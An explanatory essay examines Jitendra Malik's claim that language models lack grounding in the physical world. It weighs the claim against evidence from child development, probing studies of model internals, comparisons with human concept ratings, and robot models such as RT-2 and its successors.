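# Jitendra Malik's embodiment thesis, its critics, and the challenge from multimodal models

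## What Malik claims about language models and embodiment

Jitendra Malik is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who works on robotics and computer vision, which aims to get machines to interpret images. He took his doctorate at Stanford in 1985 before joining Berkeley, according to *Jitendra Malik*, a profile by the Geneva science foundation GESDA. The University of Washington, announcing his lecture *Robot Learning, with inspiration from child development* (2024), also listed him at Meta. In 2021 he called large language models "castles in the air". This criticism reflects his wider embodiment thesis, that a machine is unlikely to reach broad intelligence unless it perceives the world, acts in it and learns a language that connects to both.

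A large language model, or LLM, is a neural network trained on a very large body of text. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights to slightly raise the probability of the one that actually came next. After many repetitions, the network can write, translate and answer questions. BERT, the Google model that Malik used as his example in 2021, fills gaps in a sentence instead of continuing it, but it also learns from text. Either kind of network can learn that "cup" and "mug" appear in similar contexts without seeing or touching a cup.

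Grounding is the connection between words, or symbols inside a machine, and the things, perceptions or actions they are about. The worry that machines lack it is older than LLMs. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem and compared it to learning Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary, where every unknown character is defined by other unknown characters. Any meaning the symbols have is then "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) raises the same worry about patterns of word use in text, which can show that two words have similar meanings, "but not what those meanings are".

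Harnad raised the grounding problem for classical symbolic AI, programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules. As *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out, he did not aim it at neural networks, so anyone who applies it to LLMs is extending it. He also thought it could be solved. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes his proposal that perception supplies the meaning of a basic set of symbols, which a mind can combine to build the rest of its language. People can therefore talk about things they have never perceived. Malik's view is similar.

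### The workshop remark and the written response

In August 2021 Stanford University launched a research centre for what it called foundation models. Stanford CRFM (2021), the centre's workshop announcement, defined these as models trained on raw data, "potentially across multiple modalities", that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. Its examples were BERT, OpenAI's GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E. Malik sat on a panel on the workshop's first day, 23 August, and objected to the name. "I think the term 'foundation' is horribly wrong," he said, according to Wired. *Has AI found a new Foundation?* (Marcus and Davis, 2021), which also criticised the project, quoted him as saying, "These models are castles in the air. They have no foundations whatsoever." Wired also quoted him as saying of the models' language that "there is this fakeness, there is no real understanding".

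Malik (2021) used less absolute language in *Response on "Foundation Models"*, a short statement published that October. He liked the idea of training a big generic model and then adapting it, and noted that his own group had pioneered something similar for object detection in 2014. He questioned whether LLMs offer "a template for all of AI research", though he allowed that the Stanford group may not have meant to claim that much. He then listed what he considered "important components" of AI: perception, interaction, action in a physical world, commonsense physics, an understanding of other minds, and language grounded in that world. Neglecting many of them, he wrote, "is unlikely to lead to successful approaches to 'wide' AI".

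Malik did not write that embodiment is necessary for intelligence. His word "many" leaves room for a system that skips some of the list, and "unlikely" is a judgement about odds. He quoted child-development researchers who call a baby's start in life "crucial" to human intelligence, but immediately added that AI need not "slavishly mimic" that course. When he returned to the image of castles, he conceded that they were useful: "Quite useful castles they are, but they float in air without this grounding."

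Part of the statement is really about research strategy. Companies do well to invest in LLMs, Malik thought, but academia should spread its bets, because in his forty years in AI the field had tended to over-invest in whatever paradigm was current. One can accept that advice and reject everything he said about grounding. His complaint also covers less than the thing he was complaining about. It concerns models of language, whereas Stanford's definition already made room for images and other data. (Bommasani and Liang (2021), in *Reflections on Foundation Models*, gave the centre's response to its critics.)

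The thesis contains three claims that can fail separately. The grounding claim is that models trained on text lack a connection between their words and the world. The interaction claim is that making this connection requires acting and sensing the results, not just watching. The breadth claim is that a system without such grounding is unlikely to reach wide AI. Someone could accept the grounding claim but reject the breadth claim, expecting an LLM to become competent at almost everything even though its words connect to nothing. Someone who thinks video can ground a system that never moves could reject only the interaction claim. Malik defined "wide" only by contrast with "narrow". How easily the breadth claim can fail depends heavily on whether "wide" includes manual work.

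### The order of evolution

Malik tends to begin with animals. In his March 2023 faculty lecture, published by Berkeley Talks as *Jitendra Malik on the sensorimotor road to artificial intelligence* (2023), he started with the first multicellular animals that could move about, around 550 million years ago. Movement let them find food in different places, but only if they could perceive where to go, so seeing and moving arose together. He borrowed a slogan from the psychologist James Gibson: "We see in order to move and we move in order to see."

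He had described the rest of the sequence on the Lex Fridman Podcast in July 2020. In his account, our ancestors began to walk upright millions of years ago, which freed their hands. They handled objects and built tools, their brains grew, and language came sometime after that. By then they knew that the world consists of objects, that these stand in spatial relations and that some events cause others. All human languages have constructions that depend on space and time, and he argued that those notions had to come from perception and action, calling vision "the parent" and language the child.

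Malik made the argument again in August 2023, speaking to the roboticist Pieter Abbeel in The Robot Brains Podcast's *Jitendra Malik* episode. In *Grounding Language Models in the Physical World*, Pansari (2023), a listener, reports that Malik compressed human evolution into 24 hours, with language occupying only the last two or three minutes. In Pansari's summary, Malik argued that not all of intelligence could have developed in those minutes, so what a machine can learn from language alone may be limited.

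The biology may well be right, but the inference to machines does not follow. Every intermediate animal had to survive, so evolution could hardly have produced a talker before a walker. Engineers don't have that constraint. The evolutionary clock also measures how long an ability took to appear, not how much of intelligence it accounts for.

The point about space and time is better because it concerns what language contains, not just when it arrived. But it could also count against Malik. If people who have moved about in the world put space and time into their languages, a model trained on text might recover some of that structure from their writing.

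In 2020, Malik himself raised the general objection that machines need not work the way animals do, with the usual example of airplanes, which fly without flapping their wings. He answered that he "would bet on this learning like a child approach". The evolutionary argument supports a bet on that approach, but not a firmer conclusion.

### Child development

Malik took the embodiment hypothesis from *The Development of Embodied Cognition*, a 2005 paper by Smith, a psychologist, and Gasser, a computer scientist, both at Indiana University. The hypothesis is that an agent becomes intelligent by interacting with its surroundings through sensing and movement. The paper draws six lessons from babies for builders of intelligent machines: use several senses at once, develop in stages, be physical, explore, be social and learn a language. Malik told Fridman that this was common wisdom among people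 who study children but not among people who study AI.

The paper's most telling evidence comes from an experiment that changed babies' experience. Nine-month-olds are better at getting a toy out of an opaque box with an opening in one side than out of a transparent one, because they reach straight for the toy they can see and hit the transparent wall. Titzer, Thelen and Smith gave eight-month-olds either opaque or transparent buckets to play with at home. A month later, the babies who had transparent buckets quickly found the opening in the transparent box, while the others failed.

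Babies of eight to ten months who have repeatedly found a toy under one lid will search there again even after watching it disappear under another. They stop making this well-known mistake when they begin to move around by themselves. In another experiment, researchers put younger babies in walkers so that they could move around three or four months earlier than usual, and these babies learned to search correctly sooner.

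The bucket study supports the interaction claim less than it appears to, because it had no group of babies who only watched someone else handle transparent buckets. The babies may have needed to touch the buckets, or only to encounter them. The walker study is stronger evidence. Babies who cannot crawl are still carried around the house, so they are used to the view from a moving body, but controlling the movement is new to them. Even so, Smith and Gasser explain the effect by the new patterns in space and time that the baby encounters, and a video recording might contain many of those patterns too.

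The paper also contains findings that complicate Malik's ordering. Blind children use other senses to develop spatial concepts comparable to those of sighted children, so vision cannot be necessary for that development. Language also changes how children learn, in addition to building on what the senses provide. Smith and Gasser write that learning a language "changes everything". Toddlers who have learned the names of many solid objects work out that such names depend on shape, and can then extend a new name to a whole category after one example.

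Malik argues that acting helps children learn cause and effect. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that children constantly run small experiments, much as a medical researcher gives a treatment to some patients and withholds it from others. By intervening, a child can learn which of two correlated things causes the other, whereas data collected by someone else shows only that they are correlated. This is the clearest rationale he has offered for the interaction claim, but he called acting only "one way" past the barrier between correlation and causation, and said that part of the experimenting could happen in simulation. In the same conversation he said that children learn what happens in a restaurant mostly by observation, over perhaps ten visits, so on his account watching also teaches a good deal. The interaction claim is most plausible as a claim about causal knowledge and bodily skill.

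The Berkeley lecture described a robot that learned this way. A legged robot on a staircase can compute the height of the step under each foot from its joint angles. Malik's group trained its vision system to predict, from the camera image, what the joints would register 1.5 seconds later. The robot was clumsy on the first day, got further on the second and climbed all the way on the third. Its own movement supplied the training signal, so nobody had to label images, though movement is not necessarily the only way to get such a signal.

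Malik illustrated the breadth claim with learning to drive. He argued that a sixteen-year-old needs only a short course because they are already a "visual genius", with most of that ability in place by the age of two. They can therefore cope with situations no lesson covered, such as junk falling off the back of a truck. Computer vision systems at the time needed far more data for the same abilities. The example is a good argument for broad knowledge of the world before specialised training, but it does not settle where that knowledge has to come from. Malik owned a Tesla that had misjudged a skateboarder, and he granted that enough data could in principle fix the fault.

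### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers but could not match a one-year-old's perception and mobility. Malik's explanation is that people overlook the work of vision because, unlike the effort of chess, it is unconscious. He says they also fall for "the fallacy of the successful first step". Half of a vision problem may take a minute to solve, 90% a day and 99% five years, but 99.99% may not be solved in a lifetime. According to Pansari's summary of the Robot Brains interview, Malik applied Moravec's observation to LLMs, saying that their success on competitive exams had not solved locomotion or other motor skills.

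If "wide" AI includes what a toddler can do, this supports the breadth claim, but it fits poorly with the rest of the thesis. Machines that acquire abstract skills without first acquiring bodily ones are evidence that, in machines, abstract skills do not depend on bodily ones. In 2020 Malik told Fridman, "I do believe that language will be the hardest nut to crack," and his favourite test of language understanding was to read a novel and answer arbitrary questions about it. Three years later language had moved fast and robots were lagging, the reverse of what one would expect from a layered picture of intelligence.

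A shortage of data may also explain the lag. In the abstract of his 2024 lecture at the University of Washington, Malik wrote that robot learning lacks "big data" on the scale available for language and vision. If that is the main reason, the paradox reflects what people happen to have recorded and put online, and tells us little about how intelligence is built.

### Human-level AI, timelines and risk

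Malik's thesis does not rule out human-level AI. When Fridman asked him in 2020 whether anyone would ever build human-level or superhuman AI, he said yes in principle, but not in the next 20 years, which he called "a wild guess". He had a sense of the problems that needed solving in vision and robotics, but he suspected that language and high-level cognition involved problems nobody had yet identified, which made it very hard to put a date on anything. His forecast therefore depended on language being difficult, and it has held up less well than the embodiment thesis, which includes no dates.

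Malik told the Lex Fridman Podcast that unexpected breakthroughs were possible, and that in 2010 he would not have believed how well deep learning was going to work. But he considered fears of artificial general intelligence within 10 or 20 years "really unwarranted", because they assumed an unrealistic rate of progress. He wanted people to worry about risks from systems already in use, such as biased decisions about job applicants or crashes like the one in which an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. He saw safety as continuous work, as in all engineering, rather than preparation for something that "will suddenly happen on some day in 2079".

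## The case that text alone teaches a model about the physical world

The main reply to Malik's grounding claim is that text already contains information about the physical world, because the people who wrote it live there. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave a well-known version of this argument in March 2023, in a conversation with Nvidia's Jensen Huang that Thompson (2023) transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*. He said that text is "a projection of the world", and that a network that learns to predict it accurately learns a model of the world that produced it.

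### Prediction and world models

Sutskever based his argument on compression. If a model gives probability p to the word that actually comes next, an ideal code can store that word in −log₂ p bits, which is one bit for a probability of one half and about ten for one in a thousand. Training an LLM lowers the average number of bits per word over the whole text, so a model that predicts better could also store the text in less space. Sutskever held that a network can only compress text really well by representing the process that produced it, including people's motives and the situations they were in.

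He asked Huang to imagine a detective novel in which the detective is about to name the culprit on the last page. Grammar narrows the next word to a name, but picking the right name takes some grasp of the clues. He put the point more bluntly to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the same month: "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality". (A token is a word or part of a word.)

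Sutskever used color as his example of perceptual knowledge. A network that has "never seen a single photon" can still learn that red is closer to orange than to blue, because visual information slowly leaks into text. He granted that vision adds things text does not capture, but described the relation between vision and text as an "exchange rate". A person hears perhaps a billion words in a lifetime and badly needs other sources of information, while a network can read trillions. On this view, Malik's thesis could hold for children without holding for machines.

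The argument describes what a very good predictor would need to know. A real network may instead learn simpler patterns that get most words right. Training also does little to teach it facts that rarely affect what people write. For example, hardly anyone writes down how firmly to grip an egg, because readers already know from handling eggs. The argument is therefore a reason to expect an LLM to have some knowledge of the world, but only experiments can show how much and what kind.

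Nine days after the conversation with Huang, six researchers met in New York to debate a question posed by the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness, *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?* Yann LeCun, Brenden Lake and Jacob Browning took the "yes" side, and David Chalmers, Ellie Pavlick and Gary Lupyan the "no" side. In the announcement, the "yes" case was that if thinking, meaning and understanding require grounding in the senses and the environment, a model without it faces "fundamental limitations" in all three. The "no" side only had to deny that such grounding is required, so its members could still doubt that any existing LLM understands anything.

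Pavlick had already worked on evidence for the kind of example Sutskever used. According to *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023), two 2021 papers that Pavlick co-wrote found structure inside language models that resembles human perception of color and space.

### Darrell's "ungrounded" models

Trevor Darrell, like Malik, works on computer vision at Berkeley. In his 2025 slides *The Future of Visual AI*, he recalled that a vision researcher around 2022 saw LLMs as amazing at translation and reasoning, but "Definitely not 'grounded' in any real way, right?" He then asked whether LLMs are grounded and answered, "Surprisingly so!" In the abstract of another talk, *The surprising efficacy of "ungrounded" models for image and video understanding*, he called it somewhat paradoxical that a text LLM could serve as a source of knowledge in another domain.

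His main example is a system for making pictures. Image generators of the time often misinterpreted captions. When asked for a gray cat and an orange dog on the grass, Stable Diffusion left out the dog. *LLM-grounded Diffusion* (Lian, Li and colleagues, 2023), which Darrell co-authored, divides the task between two models. First, an LLM takes the caption, written instructions and a few worked examples, and gives the horizontal position, vertical position, width and height of a box for each object. Stable Diffusion then draws each object separately. For the cat, the system strengthens the link between the words "a gray cat" and the pixels inside the cat's box, and weakens it outside. The system then combines these partial drawings into one picture. Neither model needs retraining.

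The layout for the cat and dog in Darrell's slides covers an image 512 pixels square. The cat's box is 180 pixels wide and 200 high, and starts 50 pixels from the left edge. The dog's box is the same size and starts 300 pixels from the left edge. A strip of grass runs along the bottom. The plan is sensible but rough, since taken literally it places both animals 20 pixels above the grass.

Lian and colleagues tested the system on 400 captions, which asked it to leave an object out, draw a certain number of objects, match attributes to the right objects, or place objects in relation to one another. An object detector checked the pictures. Stable Diffusion alone got 37% right on average, and 77% with the LLM's layouts. The layouts themselves were right 99% of the time, so most of the remaining errors arose in the drawing. The LLM in these tests was GPT-3.5, which had learned from text alone.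 (For the pictures shown as examples, the team used GPT-4, whose training included images.)

The 99% score overstates the LLM's visual knowledge. The LLM can match an attribute to an object by copying "an orange dog" from the caption into a label, and it can leave out bananas by not listing them. Placing objects is a better test, and the layouts passed that 99% of the time too, but "left of" and "above" only require the right coordinates to be larger or smaller. The team also reported a more revealing failure, in which the LLM arranged apples on a table to suit an overhead view, but Stable Diffusion drew the table from the side, and the apples missed it. When the user asked for a side view and correct sizes, the LLM moved the boxes and the picture came out right. So the LLM had some idea of how a scene changes with the viewpoint, but hadn't specified the viewpoint in its first layout.

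Darrell's claims also have limits. His slides list what text-only LLMs know, including the layout of scenes and how things move in a video, but the last item, the poses of people interacting, has a question mark after it. He also warns that LLMs "aren't always grounded" and fill gaps with convincing but false details.

### Reading a model's internal states

A model could produce a good layout by imitating descriptions of other layouts, so researchers also look for evidence inside the network, using probes. As an LLM processes a word, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers fit a probe, which is a simple classifier or regression, to these activations to predict some fact about the word. If the probe also works on words it was not fitted to, the activations carry information about that fact.

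Gurnee and Tegmark fed the names of tens of thousands of places into Llama-2, a family of models from Meta. They stored the activations in a matrix A, with one row per place, and the true latitudes and longitudes in a matrix Y. Their probe was a table of weights W, chosen to minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where the first term measures the error and the second, with its strength set by λ, discourages large weights. Multiplying a new place's activations by W gives a guess at its position. For places around the world, the guesses from the largest model accounted for 91% of the variation in the true coordinates. The figure was 86% for places in the United States but only 36% for New York City, where many of the places were obscure. Similar probes recovered the years in which historical figures died and the release dates of songs, films and books.

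The probes could succeed even if the model contained no map, because the model might store only which country a place is in and the probe could learn where the countries are. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted probes without data from one country, then tested them on that country. For each place tested, they measured the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Chance would give a score of 0.5, and lower is better. Leaving out the country raised the score from 0.07 to 0.16, which is worse but still far from chance. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but not at the right coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark called this "weak evidence" that the model had learned the geography itself.

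They got stronger evidence that the network uses such information by intervening in it. They found a single unit in the smallest Llama-2 model whose activity tracked release dates. When they fixed that activity at different values, the model changed its prediction of the decade in which a famous song, film or book came out.

*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) refined the method and reexamined the smallest Llama-2 model using data that Gurnee and Tegmark had collected. Its probe searches for smooth functions of the date or location that the activations encode, rather than only predicting the date or coordinate itself. It found such structure for both time and space. The result describes an old model in more detail, but it is little evidence of how much physical knowledge newer models have.

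These findings are hard to reconcile with Malik's remark that the models have "no foundations whatsoever", but they are weaker evidence against his considered view. Encyclopedias print latitudes, and earlier researchers had recovered rough maps just from how often city names occur together. Malik is concerned with the space of objects within reach, where a cup can fit behind a kettle or fall off a shelf. Gurnee and Tegmark themselves wrote that the representations they found are not "a dynamic causal world model", meaning one that captures how events cause other events.

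In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied perception more directly by asking what text teaches a model that will later receive images. In over 100 controlled experiments, they trained LLMs on different mixtures of text, attached a network that turns images into numbers, and gave every model the same further training on images. They then tested the models on questions about images.

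Reasoning text, such as code, mathematics and science, was often more useful than descriptions of how things look. A small amount of visual description helped, but adding more soon made no difference, while adding reasoning text kept improving the results until it made up about three quarters of the total. The best mixture had about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description. Recognising objects and reading words in images depended more on the image network and the later visual training. Performance on those tasks fell most when Han and colleagues removed the training examples aimed at perception.

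The gains from better text were small. In the largest experiment, a text mixture chosen with vision in mind raised average accuracy on the picture questions from 37.3% to 38.6%. Han and colleagues also found that models can "hack" visual tasks through language, so some of the improvement may come from better guessing. Their results support the view that models learn much of their reasoning about scenes from text but most of their ability to see from images. This fits neither a strict reading of Malik nor the idea that enough text makes vision unnecessary.

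### Comparing models with human concepts

If models learn some kinds of knowledge from text better than others, the difference should show when their judgments of words are compared with people's. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared ratings of about 4,442 words. Thousands of people had already rated the words on 18 scales. Seven scales measured properties not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant or concrete a word is. Six measured how much people experience the thing through a given sense, and five how much they experience it through actions of a given part of the body. The study collected the same ratings from four models: GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM, trained on text alone, and GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, trained on images too.

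Xu and colleagues compared each model's agreement with individual people to people's agreement with one another. The two text-only models matched the human level of agreement in 6 of 14 comparisons on scales unrelated to sensing and moving, but in none of the 22 on sensory and motor scales. The pattern held after the researchers controlled for how concrete the words were. This is the best evidence here for the grounding claim, and Malik would expect the models to do worse on the sensory and motor scales.

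Training on images seemed to help, but unevenly. GPT-4 reached the human standard on four of the six sensory scales and two of the five motor ones, while Gemini reached it on none of them. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales closely tied to vision in people's ratings. The strength of that tie accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains across the scales, compared with 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM. GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training on images.

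GPT-4's ratings for touch and for hand and arm movement complicate the interaction claim, because they agreed with individual people's ratings better than people's ratings agreed with each other. One person's ratings are noisy, which makes that standard easier to beat. But GPT-4 had never touched anything, so either a model can learn a good deal about touch from pictures and text, or these ratings are a poor measure of what people learn by touching things.

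There is some reason to doubt the ratings. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) started with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that accepts images. Its ratings of how visual words are had almost no correlation with people's (−0.08). The team then trained it on human ratings and tested how closely its grouping of words by sensory and motor qualities matched people's. The correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.72, and training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58 for English words.

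The model gained no new senses but learned from numbers that people with senses wrote down, which is a small example of Sutskever's projection. A defender of Malik can reply that the model merely learned to fill in the questionnaire. The results partly support that reply, because training on the same kind of knowledge in question-and-answer form barely improved the ratings.

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, ran a similar comparison on 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When asked to rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, the best model had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings. The estimated ceiling, based on how well groups of people agreed with each other, was 0.89. Larger models did better. But the average covers morality and emotion as well as color and touch, so it does not show whether models still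 do worse on the sensory scales.

They also asked the models to list whatever came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". People often mention feelings and situations, while the models listed more associated words and fewer emotions or inner states. Even when the models mentioned sensory things about as often as people did, they tended to do so for different words. The best correlation with people was 0.37, against a ceiling of about 0.97, and larger models did not reliably do better.

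Chlapanis and colleagues concluded that models can recover these aspects of meaning when asked about them but, unlike people, do not draw on them spontaneously. The ratings are consistent with that conclusion. It is unclear how much this difference matters, since a model may understand "justice" well enough and still tend to answer such questions with synonyms and related words.

### Tests of the breadth claim

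In 2021 Malik wrote that LLMs had shown their power only in "narrow" settings. Their results since then have made that description harder to defend. In a March 2023 conversation that Thompson transcribed, Huang pointed to GPT-4's strong results on bar exams and on the SAT and GRE, which American universities use for admissions.

In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Both were versions of general-purpose language models and wrote their proofs in ordinary language.

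Both companies train their models on images as well as text, so these results are relevant to whether a system needs a body, but not to whether text alone is enough. They also don't settle the grounding claim, because a proof can be correct whether or not the words that led to it connect to anything.

Malik could answer that such work is the kind Moravec's paradox describes as easy for machines, since taking exams and proving theorems require no physical manipulation. That is fair, but it defends the breadth claim only if "wide" AI has to include physical skill.

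## The case that images, video and robot data supply the grounding

In Stanford's reply to Malik in October 2021, Bommasani and Liang accepted most of what he said about grounding. They quoted his list of important components of AI and agreed that all of them "involve or require grounding". But they objected that foundation models "are not just large language models" and gave three examples. CLIP had learned from paired images and text from the internet, and MERLOT from YouTube videos with transcribed speech. PIGLeT combined a pretrained language model with a neural network that modelled physical dynamics.

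The two sides agreed more than the talk of castles suggests. Bommasani and Liang conceded that the most prominent foundation models of the day were LLMs, so Malik's example was fair. They also denied the strong claim he had questioned, that foundation models alone were the foundation of AI, and they called the existing ones "shaky foundations".

It was still unclear whether pictures and recordings are enough. CLIP and MERLOT learned from what other people had photographed and filmed, and neither could move anything, so they are a reply to the grounding claim but not to the interaction claim. Liang returned to Malik's image in the title of a talk at the Santa Fe Institute, *Are Foundation Models Castles in the Air?*, which Class Central lists as part of a workshop on embodied, situated and grounded intelligence.

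### How RT-2 turns words into movements

A better test came in July 2023, when *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) described a Google model that had learned from the web and could also control a robot arm. Google already had PaLM-E, a vision-language model, which took in images and text and produced text. According to Lee's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (2026), PaLM-E could write a command such as "move the blue block to the left", but a second, smaller model had to turn the command into motion. The RT-2 team dropped the second model and trained the vision-language model to write the movements itself. They called the result a vision-language-action model, or VLA.

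RT-2 controls a robot in a loop. The robot's camera takes a picture, and the system sends it to the model with a question of the form "what action should the robot take to pick up the apple?" The model outputs a short string of numbers specifying a small movement. The robot makes that movement, and the loop repeats with a new picture and the same question. Lee estimates that one task might take dozens of rounds. The largest version had 55 billion parameters, far too many for a computer on the robot, so it ran in a data centre and completed one to three rounds a second.

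One such string is "1 128 91 241 5 101 127 217". The first number determines whether the robot ends the attempt. It is 1 in every sample in the paper, so 1 presumably means continue. The next three numbers move the gripper along three axes, and the three after that rotate it. The last sets how far the gripper opens or closes.

Each number except the first is one of 256 equal steps on a scale. If the movement scales are centred on zero, 128 means almost no movement along the first axis, 91 a moderate move in the negative direction along the second, and 241 nearly the largest move allowed along the third. Similarly, 5 is close to the largest negative rotation, 101 is a small negative rotation and 127 is almost none. Brohan and colleagues define these numbers as displacements from the gripper's current position, though Lee describes them as target coordinates. Under Brohan and colleagues' definition,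 two rounds with 241 for the third axis would move the arm about twice as far as one. Only the gripper's opening is an absolute setting.

Writing movements as numbers let the team keep the original network and its training method. The model still learned to predict the next token, but some tokens now stood for movements. One version used PaLI-X, a Google vision-language model that already had a separate token for every whole number up to 1,000. For the PaLM-E version, the team reassigned the model's 256 least-used tokens to movements. During a robot task, the model could output only tokens that made a valid movement.

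Operators collected the robot data over 17 months by steering 13 robots by remote control through kitchen tasks such as picking up cans and opening drawers, more than 130,000 times by Lee's count. Each recording had a short written instruction attached. Brohan and colleagues mixed these recordings with the images and text the models had originally learned from, most of which came from a set of about a billion captioned web images. Robot data made up about half of the mixture for PaLI-X and two thirds for PaLM-E. Keeping the web data in the mixture stopped the model from forgetting what it had learned from that data, and raised the largest model's success rate from 52% to 63% in tests with unfamiliar objects and surroundings.

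### What the web data added

The team ran about 6,000 trials. The most useful comparison is with RT-1, Google's earlier robot model, which learned from the same robot recordings but did not start from a vision-language model.

| Tasks | RT-1 | RT-2 (PaLI-X) | RT-2 (PaLM-E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions seen in training | 92% | 91% | 93% |
| Unseen objects, easier | 31% | 70% | 84% |
| Unseen objects, harder | 43% | 62% | 76% |
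| All unseen objects, backgrounds and environments | 32% | 62% | 62% |
| Symbols, such as "move coke can near 3" | 16% | 82% | 36% |
| Reasoning, such as "pick a healthy drink" | 16% | 46% | 43% |
| Recognising people in photographs | 20% | 53% | 43% |

The web data made no difference on familiar tasks, and nearly all the gain came when the robot encountered something absent from its own recordings.

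Size alone doesn't explain RT-2's gain over RT-1, although RT-2 was hundreds of times larger. When the team trained a version with 5 billion parameters from scratch, it succeeded in 9% of the unfamiliar situations, compared with 44% for the same network with web training. Brohan and colleagues warn that the PaLM-E version's earlier training included robot images that could resemble the test scenes. But the PaLI-X version had the same average success rate, and they give no such warning about it.

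The best-known trial used a can of Coke and framed photographs of Snoop Dogg, Tom Cruise and Taylor Swift. When told to "move coke can to Taylor Swift", the robot picked up the can and moved it towards the right photograph. No robot recording had included Swift. Karol Hausman, who was on the RT-2 team, later said in an interview that Lee quotes, "That was the moment where it clicked for us". As he saw it, the model had to understand from internet data who she was, connect her to the picture and connect the picture to a movement.

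RT-2 often failed at this task. The team tested one instruction for each of the three celebrities, five times each. The better version of RT-2 succeeded in 8 of the 15 runs (53%), and RT-1 succeeded in 3.

Even at that rate, the result is hard to reconcile with a strict grounding claim. RT-2 moved a physical arm to a photograph of a person whose name it had encountered only in web data. In Harnad's terms, it had connected a symbol to something outside the Chinese-only dictionary. A sceptic could say that matching a name to a face takes little understanding, and that people had already done the matching by captioning photographs. "Pick up the bag about to fall off the table" is therefore a better example, because RT-2 needed some sense of which of two bags was precariously placed to choose the right one. It did so in a demonstration that did not measure a success rate.

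### Old movements, new uses

Brohan and colleagues found that the robot learned from web data to use its skills on new objects and in response to new instructions, but not to make new movements. Its physical skills were "still limited to the distribution of skills seen in the robot data". The team had expected this limit and thought it arose because the robot recordings covered too few skills. They suggested videos of people as one possible remedy.

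The failures were mostly physical. RT-2 did badly at grasping an object by its handle, wiping with a towel, folding a towel and using tools. In a separate set-up, a smaller version that had learned to push blocks around a table recognised the correct object and moved to it, but could not control how the object moved. A pen rolled off the table, and a banana was difficult to push because the robot touched it far from its centre of mass.

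The system clearly illustrates Malik's thesis. The part that came from the web was good at naming and choosing, but the part that came from robots limited what the system could physically do. Malik's critics can answer that the words did connect to the world, and that most of that connection formed before any robot was involved.

Both readings are fair, but the result supports only a weak form of the interaction claim. RT-2 learned its motor skills by imitating recordings of people steering robots. During training it did not try actions of its own or learn from its own mistakes, so it did not experiment in the way Malik says children do.

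### Robot models since RT-2

Hausman later co-founded Physical Intelligence, which builds general-purpose robot models, and became its chief executive. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026), the company reported that its π0.7 model folded clothes with two industrial arms after learning to fold only on much smaller, hobby-grade robots. The model had practised other tasks on the industrial arms, so it was combining its folding skill with what it had learned about those arms. That is still more than RT-2 could do, and it means that a robot doesn't need to learn every skill in its own body.

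A general robot model usually still needs some experience of a new task or machine, however. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened its newest models to outside developers. *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes how developers upload data, train the model further on it and run the result on their own robots. The company says that its general models greatly reduce the data and effort needed for a new task or machine, but these developers still have to supply some bodily experience in the form of data.

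Google's robot models have moved from controlling a single arm to controlling the whole body. In July, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced a model that controls a humanoid "from feet to fingertips". The Chinese news outlet 观点新媒体 reported in *谷歌DeepMind推出Gemini Robotics 2* (2026) that this one model handles walking, squatting, reaching and two-handed manipulation, and that it removed a light bulb 92% of the time. Constantin, in *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (2026), thought its dexterity still lagged. In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the next version, and Google presented greater dexterity and reliability as its main improvements.

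Three years earlier, RT-2 could not fold a towel, so the progress is real. Malik's warning about the successful first step still applies to the light-bulb result, because a 92% success rate means about one failure in every twelve attempts, which is high for a machine meant to work unattended.

### Learning from a single demonstration

Some newer models can pick up a task from one recorded example. The user puts the recording into the model's input, and the model carries out the task without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. LLMs have long done the equivalent with text, continuing a pattern after one or two examples.

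Paxton (2026) surveyed these results in August in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics* and argued that demonstrations are useful because language leaves too much out. "Put away the groceries" does not specify where the milk goes or which way the labels should face, while a recording shows exactly how to move at each moment. He points out that people who want to repair a dryer go to YouTube rather than Wikipedia. His argument is about giving instructions, but it also supports Malik's suspicion that text is a poor record of physical skill.

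The most detailed figures come from Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published the same month. The model takes in video, language, other sensor data and proprioception, the robot's sense of its own joint positions and movement. Its memory holds the last 30 seconds. A person performs a task once with a pair of handheld grippers, and the 3-to-12-second recording goes into that memory. The robot succeeded 59% of the time on average across ten short tasks, including opening jars and taking money out of a wallet. Ten small rounds of further training on five minutes of demonstrations raised the average to 83% but changed the model's weights by less than 0.15%, so most of the necessary ability was apparently already in the model.

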